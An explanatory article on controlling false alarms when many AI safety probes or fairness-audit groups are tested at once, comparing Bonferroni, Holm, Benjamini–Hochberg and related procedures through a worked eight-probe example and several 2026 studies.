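# Controlling error rates when many AI safety tests are run at once

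## Why many safety tests produce false alarms

Multiple testing, also called the multiple comparisons problem, arises when an analyst runs many statistical tests and acts on whichever results stand out. Each test has some chance of a wrong result, so the chance of at least one wrong result grows with the number of tests. Statisticians worked on the problem from the 1950s, mostly for experiments with a modest number of comparisons. The problem became larger in the 1990s, when genetics laboratories began to measure thousands of genes at once.

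The safety evaluation of AI models now has the same structure. Before a developer releases a language model, people or programs usually try to draw harmful responses out of it, a practice that the field calls red teaming. They may look for weapons instructions, harassment, leaked personal data and many other failures. Each kind of failure gets its own set of prompts and its own scoring rule, which together make up a probe, and all the probes that an evaluator runs on a model in one evaluation make up a battery. (Researchers who study the inside of models use "probe" for something else, a classifier on a model's internal activations, as in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).)

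False alarms can be very common when nobody corrects for the number of tests. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied existing methods in which one language model searches for patterns in another model's behaviour. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, they checked the reported patterns on fresh samples and found that, on average, between 40% and 95% were false, depending on the method. These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary battery of safety tests, because letting a language model make up its own hypotheses leaves more room for error than using a fixed list of probes.

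### From a probe to a p-value

One harmful response is enough to prove that a model can produce it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red teaming as a kind of existence proof, which needs no statistics. An evaluator does need statistics to estimate how often the model fails. The prompts are then a sample from a larger population of prompts, and a judge (a person or a model) scores each response as harmful or not. The share of harmful responses in the sample estimates the probe's harmful rate, which is the probability that a prompt from the population produces a harmful response.

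The evaluator has to define what counts as one trial. Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response each time. If the evaluator samples 392 responses and counts the prompt as a failure when any of them is harmful, the chance of a failure rises to 98%, although the model has not changed. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate this figure for a published attack that worked this way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a case where it is unclear what counts as one trial. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader cannot work out the rate per response.

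Testers next set a tolerance, which is the harmful rate above which a probe counts as a real failure. The null hypothesis is that the model's harmful rate is within tolerance. Flagging a probe means rejecting that hypothesis because so many harmful responses would be too unlikely if it were true.

The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many harmful responses as were observed if the true harmful rate equals the tolerance. If the prompts are independent draws, the count of harmful responses follows a binomial distribution. For k harmful responses out of n at tolerance t, the p-value is then the sum of C(n, j) × t^j × (1 − t)^(n − j) over all j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of n. Statisticians call this test exact because it uses no approximation. More generally, a p-value is any number that, when the null hypothesis is true, falls at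 or below each level α with probability at most α. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

### Eight probes

The running example is a battery of eight probes, A to H. Each probe has its own 200 independent prompts, with one response per prompt, and the tolerance for every probe is a 2% rate of harmful responses. A model exactly at tolerance would average four harmful responses per probe.

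| Probe | Harmful responses out of 200 | Observed rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 7.0% | 0.00006 |
| B | 12 | 6.0% | 0.00079 |
| C | 11 | 5.5% | 0.0025 |
| D | 10 | 5.0% | 0.0075 |
| E | 9 | 4.5% | 0.020 |
| F | 8 | 4.0% | 0.049 |
| G | 5 | 2.5% | 0.37 |
| H | 4 | 2.0% | 0.57 |

By convention, many analysts reject a null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below 0.05. An evaluator who applied this threshold to each probe separately would flag six of the eight.

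The convention is reasonable for a single probe. If the model's true harmful rate is 2%, a count of eight or more occurs 4.9% of the time. If the rate is well within the tolerance, say 1%, it occurs in about one in a thousand evaluations. The risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, and comes close to that only when the true rate is right at the tolerance limit.

If eight independent probes all have true null hypotheses, and each has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of one or more false alarms is up to 34% (1 − 0.95^8). With a hundred such probes, the chance is up to 99.4%, and the expected number of false alarms is up to five.

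Despite these figures, some of the six results in the table are almost certainly real failures. If all eight null hypotheses were true and the tests were independent, six or more p-values below 0.05 would occur in fewer than one in a million evaluations. The evaluator cannot tell from the 0.05 rule which failures are real, but E and F are the most doubtful.

### Errors in one test and errors in a family

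A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which in the example means flagging a probe whose harmful rate is within tolerance. A type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, which leaves a real failure unflagged. Power is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis, and here it depends on how far the true rate exceeds the tolerance. With 200 prompts and a cutoff of eight harmful responses, the evaluator has a 55% chance of flagging a probe whose true rate is 4%, twice the tolerance, and a 79% chance if the true rate is 5%.

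Raising the cutoff from eight harmful responses to eleven reduces the risk of a false alarm on one probe from 4.9% to 0.25%, but it also reduces power, the chance of catching the 4% failure, from 55% to 18%. All correction methods involve some version of this trade-off, and they differ in how much power they lose for a given reduction in false alarms.

Before choosing a method, the evaluator has to decide which tests belong together. A family is the set of hypotheses over which one error rate applies. If the eight probes are split into two families of four and each probe is tested at 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is at most 18.5% in either family, but still up to 34% for the whole battery. The evaluator must define the family before seeing the results. Someone who runs eight probes and reports only the two most striking still has a family of eight. The software library *evalci* (2026),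 which compares language models, therefore applies its corrections to every comparison the user ran, including those the user might prefer to leave out. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of the safety cost of running language models with fewer of their internal components active, explicitly names a "confirmatory family" made up of one reduced setting, three ways of framing the prompts and all the affected models, with a single judge.

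The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection in the family. The 34% above is an FWER. Nobody knows in advance which null hypotheses are true, so a useful guarantee on the FWER has to hold for every combination of true and false ones. Statisticians call this strong control.

This may be stricter than necessary for a large battery of tests. Shalizi (2024), in *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons*, gives the example of brain imaging, where his first data set involved about sixteen thousand tests, one for each small block of brain. Wrongly marking one or two blocks as active would do little harm. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed an error rate for such situations, the false discovery rate (FDR). Let R be the number of rejections in one run and V the number of false rejections. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V divided by R, or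 zero when there are no rejections. The FDR is the expected value of the FDP, which is its average over many hypothetical repetitions of the whole evaluation.

If E and F were within tolerance, the list of six flags would have an FDP of one third. The evaluator doesn't know which null hypotheses are true and so can't calculate the FDP, but a procedure can still bound its average.

The FDR is never larger than the FWER. The FDP is 0 in a run with no false rejections and at most 1 in any other run, so its average, the FDR, cannot exceed the share of runs with at least one false rejection, which is the FWER. When every null hypothesis is true, every rejection is false, so the FDP is 1 in any run with a rejection and the two rates are equal.

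The FWER and the FDR differ once some of the failures are real. Suppose that A to D fail so badly that the evaluator flags them every time, while E to H are exactly at tolerance and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The FWER is 18.5%. The FDR is only 3.9%, because a false flag usually appears alongside four true ones and so makes up a fifth of the list. That 3.9% is an average over many runs. In 81% of runs the list contains no false flags, and in most of the others one of its five flags is false. A developer with a single list may therefore have one with a much higher share of false flags than the FDR.

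### Flagging and certifying

So far the evaluator has had to prove that something is wrong. An evaluator can instead require proof that the model is safe. The null hypothesis is then that the harmful rate is at or above tolerance, and the evaluator certifies a probe by rejecting that hypothesis. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets up certification this way.

To test whether a probe's rate is below 2%, the evaluator uses the same count but calculates the probability of a count this low or lower if the rate is 2%. For probe H, with four harmful responses, that probability is 0.63, so the evaluator, who cannot flag H, is also far from being able to certify it. With only 200 prompts, a probe would need zero harmful responses to pass at the 0.05 level (its p-value would be 0.018). "Not flagged" is thus a much weaker description than "safe", and a developer who reports an unflagged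 probe as safe has skipped this second test.

The reversal also changes whom a false rejection harms. In flagging, a false rejection is a false alarm. It mainly harms the developer, whose staff chase a problem that does not exist and may delay a release, and the people who would have used the model in the meantime. In certifying, a false rejection is a false assurance, which harms users and third parties who never chose to use the model. Type II errors switch these harms, since flagging can miss a failure and expose the public to it, while certifying can withhold a safe model.

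An evaluation that "controlled the error rate at 5%" has limited only false rejections. When the tests are used to flag unsafe models, that limit protects the developer. The public is protected by the tests' power, meaning their chance of detecting a real problem, which the 5% figure doesn't measure. Kaur proposes basing the standard of evidence on how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. A regulator might consider it a hundred times worse, and anyone who holds that view would find it hard to defend a rule that strictly limits false alarms but leaves missed failures to chance.

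Certification can also involve a family of tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) is a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They allowed for at most ten new types of behaviour and set a family-wise level of 0.05 for ruling out that any of these was common. With about 700,000 samples, "common" meant occurring more than 0.00286% of the time. The conclusion also relied on the assumption that the search would catch every new type that occurred ten or more times in the sample.

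### Why the results of different probes move together

The 34% assumed independent tests, and the p-values in the table assumed independent prompts within each probe. Real batteries often violate both assumptions.

Within a probe, responses are usually correlated because many prompts share a template. To produce 200 prompts, evaluators usually write perhaps twenty patterns and fill each in ten ways, and a model that responds harmfully to one version of a pattern tends to do so for the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect, which is 1 + (s − 1) × ρ, where s is the number of prompts per pattern and ρ is the correlation between responses within a pattern. With ten prompts per pattern and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 200 prompts carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. Kaur notes that this is only an approximation,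 but the correlation clearly makes counts vary more than the binomial distribution allows. Eight or more harmful responses will therefore occur by chance more than 4.9% of the time, and the p-values in the table would be too small. Repeated responses to one prompt cause the same problem.

Shared templates also make probes' results correlated. If several probes use the same role-play pattern and that pattern happens to work well on the model, all their counts go up together. The correlation is even stronger when probes share prompts, for example when an evaluator scores one set of responses for both harassment and incitement to violence, because an unlucky draw of prompts then affects both counts.

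The FWER, the chance of at least one false alarm, depends on how the tests are correlated. Shalizi gives its limits as α and m times α for m tests at level α when all null hypotheses are true. For eight tests at 0.05, that range is 5% to 40%. Independent tests give 34%, and tests that always agree give 5%. The expected number of false alarms is 0.4 in every case, so when positive correlation makes false alarms occur in fewer evaluations, each affected evaluation has more of them on average. If the eight tests always agree, about one evaluation in 20 has eight false alarms and the rest have none.

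When the same judge scores every probe, its errors bias all the results, and more data does not remove the bias. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate of harm is, on average, the judge's true positive rate times the real rate of harm, plus its false positive rate times the rate of harmless responses. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them but also marks 2% of harmless responses as harmful. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or 2.9%, which is over the tolerance. The chance of eight or more harmful scores in 200 rises to about 22%, from 0.1% with a perfect judge. Adding prompts makes a false alarm more likely, because the test then measures the inflated rate more precisely. Correcting for multiple testing does not help either, because the p-values are correct for the rate at which the judge marks responses as harmful,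 not for the real rate of harm.

False positive rates of 2% may be optimistic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under several kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the category of harm. The human labels covered only responses that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. That set is harder to judge than the full set of responses, and it leaves missed harms largely unmeasured. Even so, the variation between categories is a problem for a battery of tests, because a judge that errs more on propaganda than on explicit violence will push some probes over the tolerance and not others.

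## A fixed battery of eight probes: Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

A correction is easiest to apply when the evaluator fixes the whole battery before running any of it, as with probes A to H. The procedures in the table need only the eight p-values and a chosen level α, here 0.05, and each returns a list of flags. The table lists the p-values from smallest to largest, and each row gives the threshold that each procedure applies at that position.

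| Probe | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) | Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00006 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.0023 |
| B | 0.00079 | 0.00625 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0046 |
| C | 0.0025 | 0.00625 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 | 0.0069 |
| D | 0.0075 | 0.00625 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.0092 |
| E | 0.020 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 | 0.0115 |
| F | 0.049 | 0.00625 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | 0.0138 |
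| G | 0.37 | 0.00625 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | 0.0161 |
| H | 0.57 | 0.00625 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0184 |
| Probes flagged | | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Without correction, an evaluator flags six probes, A to F. All four procedures flag A, B and C but not F. All except Bonferroni also flag D, and only BH flags E.

### Bonferroni

In the single-step Bonferroni correction, the evaluator divides α by the number of tests, m, and flags every probe whose p-value is at or below the result, here 0.05/8 = 0.00625.

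Bonferroni works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound). Each probe that is within tolerance has at most a 0.625% chance of a false flag, and there are at most eight such probes, so the FWER is at most 5%. The union bound holds however the events are related, so Bonferroni needs no assumption about how the results of different probes depend on each other. It does need valid p-values, as do the other procedures in the table.

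Bonferroni only partly deserves its reputation for being wasteful. If all eight null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, the FWER is 4.9%, so the union bound is very close to the 5% the evaluator was willing to accept. Bonferroni is much more conservative when the tests are strongly correlated. If all eight always agree, the FWER is 0.625%, an eighth of the accepted rate.

### Holm and closed testing

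Sture Holm published a stepwise version in 1979:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with α/m. If it is larger, stop and flag nothing.
2. Otherwise flag that probe and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and flag nothing from there on.

In the example, A to D pass. E fails, because 0.020 is above 0.0125, and the procedure ends.

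Closed testing, a general method for controlling the FWER, explains why Holm's thresholds can safely loosen after each flag. For each of the 255 non-empty subsets of the eight probes, consider the joint hypothesis that all the probes in it are within tolerance. The evaluator tests each joint hypothesis at 0.05 and flags a probe only after rejecting the hypothesis for every subset that contains it. One subset consists of exactly the probes that really are within tolerance. A false flag would require the evaluator to reject that subset's hypothesis, which happens with probability at most 0.05.

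Holm's procedure is closed testing with a Bonferroni test for each subset. The evaluator rejects a subset of s probes if its smallest p-value is at or below 0.05/s. For probe D, the hardest subset to reject is D to H, which has five members and a smallest p-value of 0.0075, below 0.05/5. Subsets that also contain A, B or C are easier to reject because those probes have such small p-values. For probe E, the hardest subset is E to H, whose smallest p-value is 0.020, above 0.05/4, so E is not flagged. Because only the hardest subset matters for each probe, the evaluator needs at most eight comparisons instead of 255.

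Holm's thresholds are never below Bonferroni's, and Holm requires no extra assumptions, so it always flags at least as many probes under the same guarantee. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* notes that Holm is slightly harder to implement, but that is hardly a reason to use Bonferroni when a computer does the calculation.

### Benjamini–Hochberg

BH controls the FDR, the average share of false flags in the list. It searches from the other end:

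1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest position i at which the p-value is at or below iα/m.
3. Flag the probe at that position and every probe with a smaller p-value, including any that missed their own thresholds.

In the example, the p-values for H, G and F exceed their thresholds. E's p-value of 0.020 is below its threshold of 0.0313, so the search stops there and BH flags A to E.

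Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, collects short proofs that this works, one of which uses a replacement trick. The FDR is the average of V/R, where V is the number of true null hypotheses that BH rejected. The FDR is therefore a sum with one term for each true null. The term for true null k is the average of a quantity that equals 1/R when BH rejects k and 0 otherwise.

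Let R\* be the number of rejections BH would make if k's p-value were zero and the others were unchanged. If BH already rejects k, then R\* equals R, because lowering k's p-value further doesn't change the number of rejections. BH therefore rejects k as one of r rejections exactly when R\* is r and k's p-value is at or below rα/m. R\* depends only on the other probes' p-values, so if k's p-value is independent of them, the probability of both events is at most rα/m times the probability that R\* is r. Multiplying this bound by 1/r gives α/m times the probability that R\* is r. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all values of r, so each true null contributes at most α/m to the FDR. With m₀ true nulls, the FDR is at most m₀α/m, which is never more than α.

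The thresholds rise in a straight line so that this cancellation works. Suppose E is within tolerance. If the other results would make E one of five flags, its p-value must be at most 0.03125 for it to be flagged, and that false flag would make up a fifth of the list. If they would make E one of two flags, its p-value must be at most 0.0125, and the false flag would make up half the list. In both cases, the threshold multiplied by the false flag's share of the list is 0.00625.

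If every probe is within tolerance, the FDR equals the FWER, so BH also keeps the chance of any false flag at or below 5%. Statisticians call this weak control of the FWER, because the guarantee can fail once some probes are out of tolerance. In the earlier case of four certain flags and four probes exactly at tolerance, with independent, continuous p-values, BH has about a 12% chance of raising at least one false flag, although the FDR is 2.5%.

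### When probes are not independent

The proof assumed independent p-values, but shared prompts and templates can make them dependent. In 2001 Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed that BH keeps its guarantee under positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Wang defines PRDS using each true null k and each event that still holds when any p-value rises, such as "at least three p-values exceed 0.2". The probability of that event, given that k's p-value is at most x, must never fall as x rises. Loosely, learning that a harmless probe has a smaller p-value must not make large p-values more likely for the other probes.

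Only one step of the proof changes. Given that k's p-value is at most rα/m, the probability of exactly r rejections is the probability of at least r minus the probability of at least r + 1. Under PRDS, the subtracted probability can only fall or stay the same if the condition is loosened to k's p-value being at most (r + 1)α/m. Substituting this second value therefore gives an upper bound on the difference. When these bounds are added over all r, adjacent terms cancel and leave at most 1, so each true null again contributes at most α/m.

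A role-play template that raises several probes' counts together produces roughly the kind of dependence PRDS requires. But an evaluator can't confirm PRDS from one run of a battery, and *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) calls the condition quite restrictive. Many analysts use BH anyway because they believe realistic dependence makes it too strict more often than too lenient. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, gives this practice some support. PRDS is sufficient for BH but not necessary, and the proof requires only that one particular average over the true nulls be at most 1. An evaluator can't check that average from a single run either, so this result is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that BH is valid for the battery.

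Negative dependence is the greater worry. It can arise when a judge must put each harmful response into exactly one category, so that a response counted as harassment cannot also count as incitement. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY) is valid under any form of dependence. The evaluator divides α by the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m and runs BH at the reduced level. For eight probes the sum is 2.72, which lowers the level from 0.05 to 0.0184. For a hundred probes the sum is 5.19 and the level is 0.0096.

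The harmonic sum comes from a worst case. The range of p-values from 0 to α can be divided into m bands, each α/m wide. If a true null's p-value lands in band j, BH can reject it only as part of a list of at least j rejections, so it makes up at most 1/j of that list. A uniform p-value lands in each band with probability α/m, so the null contributes at most α/m times the harmonic sum to the false discovery rate. To reach this bound, the other p-values would have to produce a list of exactly j rejections whenever this one lands in band j. Most of BY's penalty is there to protect against this pattern, which real batteries are unlikely to produce.

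BY and Holm both flag A to D in the example. Holm is the better choice here because it also allows any dependence and controls a stricter error rate. With eight probes, every BY threshold is lower than Holm's, so BY can flag more only because it starts at the largest p-value and works down. For example, eight p-values of 0.018 would all pass under BY and all fail under Holm. In larger batteries, BY's middle thresholds are higher than Holm's. BY also has less power than it could have with the same protection. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) constructs a replacement that dominates it under arbitrary dependence. An evaluator who knows how the probes depend on each other can calibrate the thresholds to that dependence and avoid the worst-case penalty.

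### Estimating how many probes are within tolerance

BH at level α holds the FDR to m₀α/m, where m₀ is the number of the m probes that are within tolerance. If only three of the eight probes are within tolerance, running BH at 5% holds the FDR to 1.9%. An evaluator who knew m₀ could run BH at a higher level and flag more probes while still keeping the FDR within 5%.

John Storey proposed estimating the share of true nulls from the large p-values. If the null hypothesis is true and the rate is exactly at tolerance, a continuous p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of them exceed 0.5. Probes with serious failures rarely produce p-values that large. The usual estimate is the number of p-values above 0.5, plus 1, divided by m/2. In the example, only H's p-value exceeds 0.5, so the estimate is 2/4, or 0.5. The evaluator then runs BH at 0.05/0.5 = 0.10, which raises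 F's threshold to 0.075 and adds F to the list.

That is a lot to conclude from a single large p-value. With eight probes, each further p-value above 0.5 raises the estimate by 0.25. Safety tests also produce more large p-values than the method's assumptions imply, because most acceptable probes are well within tolerance. A probe with a true rate of 1% has a p-value above 0.5 in about 95% of evaluations. A battery of eight such probes would usually give an estimated share above 2, even though a share cannot exceed 1, and the evaluator would then run BH at about 0.023, which is stricter than BH without the adjustment.

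Goeman describes this as a general drawback of such estimates, which gain power when failures are common and lose it when they are rare. He adds that none of them has been proved valid under PRDS. His alternative, closed BH, is valid under PRDS and never rejects fewer hypotheses than BH. Very small p-values make it easier for closed BH to reject hypotheses with larger ones. On well-known data sets at level 0.05, the gains were modest: 12 rejections instead of 11 among 34 hypotheses, 801 instead of 767 among 4,289, and no gain among 15. Closed BH belongs to a wider class of procedures with settings that the analyst must fix before seeing the data. For the eight probes, some permitted settings also lead to F being flagged, so BH does not flag F partly because it is stricter than it needs to be.

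### Why small counts make exact tests stricter

D's ten harmful responses give a p-value of 0.0075, which narrowly misses Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00625. Counts are whole numbers, so only certain p-values are possible. The next smaller one is 0.0025, for eleven harmful responses. A threshold of 0.00625 therefore has the same effect as a threshold of 0.0025.

As a result, Bonferroni at a nominal 5% keeps the chance of a false flag in this battery to about 2%. Leaving the other 3% unused reduces power. The evaluator catches a probe with a true rate of 4% in 18% of evaluations when eleven harmful responses are required, but would catch it in 28% if ten were enough. BH also stays well below its 5% limit, flagging something in about 2.1% of evaluations if all eight probes are independent and exactly at tolerance.

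In *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests*, Heller and Gur (2011) address the same problem in reports of adverse drug reactions, where many counts are small. They say BH can be highly conservative for such data and offer more powerful alternatives that use the p-values each test can produce. The software package *DiscreteFDR* (2019) implements methods of this type that control the FDR when the p-values are independent.

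For a small battery, the evaluator can recover most of the loss by setting the cutoffs by hand. A cutoff of ten for all eight probes would be too lenient, because the false-alarm probabilities would add up to 6.0%. A cutoff of ten for six probes and eleven for the other two brings the total down to 4.99%. The evaluator must choose the six before the run, which is a crude way of giving some probes more weight. Adding prompts also helps, because the gaps between possible p-values shrink as the counts grow.

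### When to control the FWER and when the FDR

The choice between controlling the FWER and the FDR depends mainly on what happens after a flag. If a single flag blocks a release, one false flag is enough to block it, so the evaluator should limit the chance of any false flag, which is the FWER. If a team investigates each flag instead, a false flag wastes some of the team's time, and the FDR is roughly the share of time wasted.

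*TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing medical AI models, gives the usual advice to control the FDR in large exploratory studies and the FWER where errors are severe, as in clinical trials. (Its FDR formula mislabels V, the number of false positives, as the number of false negatives.) A false rejection in a drug trial typically approves a treatment that does not work, so the equivalent error in a safety evaluation is a false certificate, not a false flag. The severity of the harms that a battery looks for is therefore a good reason for strict FWER control of certificates, but not of flags.

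With a hundred probes instead of eight, Bonferroni's threshold drops to 0.0005, so flagging a probe requires 13 harmful responses out of 200, and the chance of catching a 4% failure rate falls to 6%. If BH flags 20 of the hundred, its threshold is 0.01, so ten harmful responses are enough and the chance is 28%. In the eight-probe example, Holm flags only one fewer probe than BH, and many evaluators would accept that for the stronger guarantee.

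FDR control also restricts how people may use the list afterwards, because it applies only to the complete list. If a manager picks out the two flags that concern weapons, the share of false flags among those two may be far above 5%. A guarantee for every possible selection would have to cover the selection containing exactly the false flags. That selection is 100% false whenever it is not empty, so its FDR is the probability of at least one false flag, which is the FWER. An evaluator who expects readers to quote single flags should therefore use Holm.

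The FDR is an average over many evaluations, so a single list can contain a larger share of false flags. If BH produced five flags every time, an FDR of 5% would allow a quarter of the lists to contain one false flag each, a share of 20%. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, at most one evaluation in ten can produce a list in which at least half the flags are false.

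### How two studies chose their families

Every threshold in the table depends on m, and therefore on which tests the evaluator counts as one family. Two 2026 studies that used BH on language models defined the family differently.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, asked whether models have consistent preferences. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable, and had models choose between these versions and 30 other statements. For each ladder, they tested whether a version's position helped predict the model's choices. They shuffled the positions 200 times, and the p-value was the share of shuffles that predicted as well as the real order, counting the real order as one of the shuffles. They then applied BH at 0.05 to the ladders separately for each of 16 model configurations, and about 95% of the ladders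 passed.

Correcting within each model fits a claim about one model, but it would fit less well if someone searched all 16 models for any with a significant ladder. If 15 of the models had no real pattern and their results were independent, the chance that BH would pass at least one of their ladders could be as high as 54%. In this study, at least 85% of each model's ladders passed, so the choice hardly affects the conclusion.

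The number of shuffles affected the correction more. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, while BH's first threshold for 100 ladders is 0.0005. BH could therefore pass either no ladders or at least ten. Bonferroni could not have passed any, however strong the pattern. An evaluator running permutation tests on a large battery has to base the number of shuffles on the size of the family.

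The paper's appendix misstates BH's guarantee. It says that if the researchers declare k ladders coherent, FDR control at 5% guarantees that the expected number of false ones is at most 0.05 × k, rounded up. But the FDR averages the false share over all repetitions of the study, including those with no rejections, and BH does not bound the average among runs that end with exactly k. When every null hypothesis is true, for example, BH rejects something in at most 5% of runs, but all k rejections in those runs are false. The error does little harm in a study where nearly every ladder passes, but in a safety battery where most probes are clean, it could lead a reader to trust a short list of flags far too much. The appendix also presents BH as a remedy for an inflated family-wise error rate, which BH controls only in the weak sense.

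In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) corrected over much smaller families of tests. They sent three models identical requests for advice in Spanish, introduced by Chilean names that suggest a gender or a social status, and compared the answers in nine domains such as employment and health. In one analysis, they looked for words that appeared more often for one group and applied BH to all the word tests within each comparison. Other measures, such as sentiment and sentence structure, gave one p-value per comparison, which they did not correct. They also did not correct jointly across domains, models and metrics.

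The paper reports that employment showed the most consistent differences by social status. Twelve uncorrected measures, nine domains and three models allow up to 324 tests of status alone. If the names made no difference, about 16 of these tests would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and some domain would always look worst. The paper acknowledges this and recommends treating patterns across domains as descriptive. It also recommends hierarchical FDR control, which tests groups of hypotheses first and then tests the individual hypotheses in the groups that pass.

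In the employment results, GPT-4o mini gave more positive answers to high-status names, with a p-value below 0.001. Chance would produce only about 0.3 p-values that small in 324 tests. The differences in hedging and in rated helpfulness had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 and could easily be false alarms. Qwen-2.5 also showed a difference in sentiment with a p-value below 0.001, but in favour of low-status names. No choice of test family would show what caused these differences, because the study used only one first name for each combination of gender and status. Every low-status man was called Byron, so the models may have been responding to that name rather than to status.

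## Fairness audits: flagging the groups a model fails

A model that predicts well on average can still fail particular groups of people. An auditor who looks for those groups runs one hypothesis test for each group, and so faces the same problem as a red team running many probes. Cherian and Candès (2024) address this with multiple testing in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. Their auditor needs only the true outcomes and the model's predictions for cases that the developer held out of training, not access to the model itself.

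Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores for 6,781 people, with a record of whether each reoffended within two years. Earlier analyses had compared defendants by race. Cherian and Candès also wanted to find narrower groups, such as young African-American women, so they tested 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. (One passage in Cherian and Candès's 2023 preprint gives 48.)

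### From a group to a p-value

A group's disparity is the average of some performance measure within the group, minus a target. For COMPAS, the measure was the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk. The target was the false positive rate across all defendants. The null hypothesis for each group was that its disparity was at most 0.05.

Cherian and Candès describe a flagged group as having a rate "at least 5%" above average, but the formula subtracts one rate from another, so this means 5 percentage points. If 30% of all non-reoffenders were rated high-risk, the threshold for flagging a group would be 35%, not 31.5%.

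The p-values come from the bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by resampling the data:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original records, with replacement.
2. Recalculate every group's disparity and note how far it has moved from the original estimate.
3. Repeat many times (500 in their experiments).
4. For each group, take the median size of these movements and divide it by 0.674. If the movements follow a normal distribution, this gives the standard error.
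5. Divide the amount by which the observed disparity exceeds 0.05 by the standard error. The p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable is larger than the result.

(The published algorithm divides by 0.773 in step 4, apparently because it prints the normal distribution function where its inverse belongs. Anyone who implemented it literally would get standard errors 13% too small, and too many flags.)

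Suppose the overall rate is 30% and a group contains 150 people who did not reoffend, 66 of whom were rated high-risk. The group's rate is 44% and its disparity is 14 points, nine more than the tolerance. If we ignore the error in the overall rate, the standard error is about 4.1 points and the p-value is about 0.013. With BH at 10% over 58 groups, the eighth threshold is 0.0138, so this group would be flagged if at least seven others had p-values at or below that threshold.

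Cherian and Candès ran BH on COMPAS at an FDR of 10%. They show the flagged groups in diagrams without giving a total, but report that nearly every group aged under 25 was flagged. Among African-American defendants, the excess was concentrated in the young. They also looked for groups whose positive predictive value (the share of people rated high-risk who reoffended) was at least five points below average, and flagged three: women, women under 25, and white women under 25.

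### Why flags and certificates get different guarantees

Cherian and Candès give two reasons for using the FDR when flagging. They consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. They also expect most groups to be within tolerance, so they prefer an error rate measured against the number of flags rather than the number of groups tested. They add that an FDR of 10% implies that about 90% of the flagged groups really exceed the limit, but this is true only on average over repeated audits.

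For certificates, they require a simultaneous guarantee, meaning control of the FWER. They also offer confidence bounds on the disparities that hold for all groups at once, so a reader can pick any group, even after seeing the results, and still rely on its bound.

To calculate these bounds, the auditor rescales the errors so that tiny groups don't dominate, then records the largest error across all groups in each bootstrap resample. A high percentile of these maxima sets the margin for every group. Groups that share members tend to have similar errors, and the maxima reflect this, so the margin can be smaller than Bonferroni's.

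The guarantee for certificates holds only in large samples. In one simulation, all the groups were essentially at the threshold, which is the hardest case, and the intended FWER was 10%. The actual rate was 14.5% with 100 observations, 17% with 400 and 9.5% with 1,600. Each figure comes from only 200 trials, but 17% is too high to be explained by chance. An auditor with a few hundred observations therefore can't rely on the error rate being 10%.

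### Overlapping groups and small groups

Many of the 58 groups overlap. For example, a white woman under 25 belongs to at least three of them. Cherian and Candès prove that BH controls the FDR when no groups overlap, and also when groups overlap but the performance measure can only be 0 or 1. In the second case, they show that the p-values satisfy PRDS, the form of positive dependence under which BH is valid.

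The 0-or-1 condition ensures that a person who belongs to two groups pushes both groups' estimates in the same direction, because a score of 1 is at or above both averages and a score of 0 is at or below both. An intermediate score could fall between the two averages, raising one estimate and lowering the other, which would create negative dependence.

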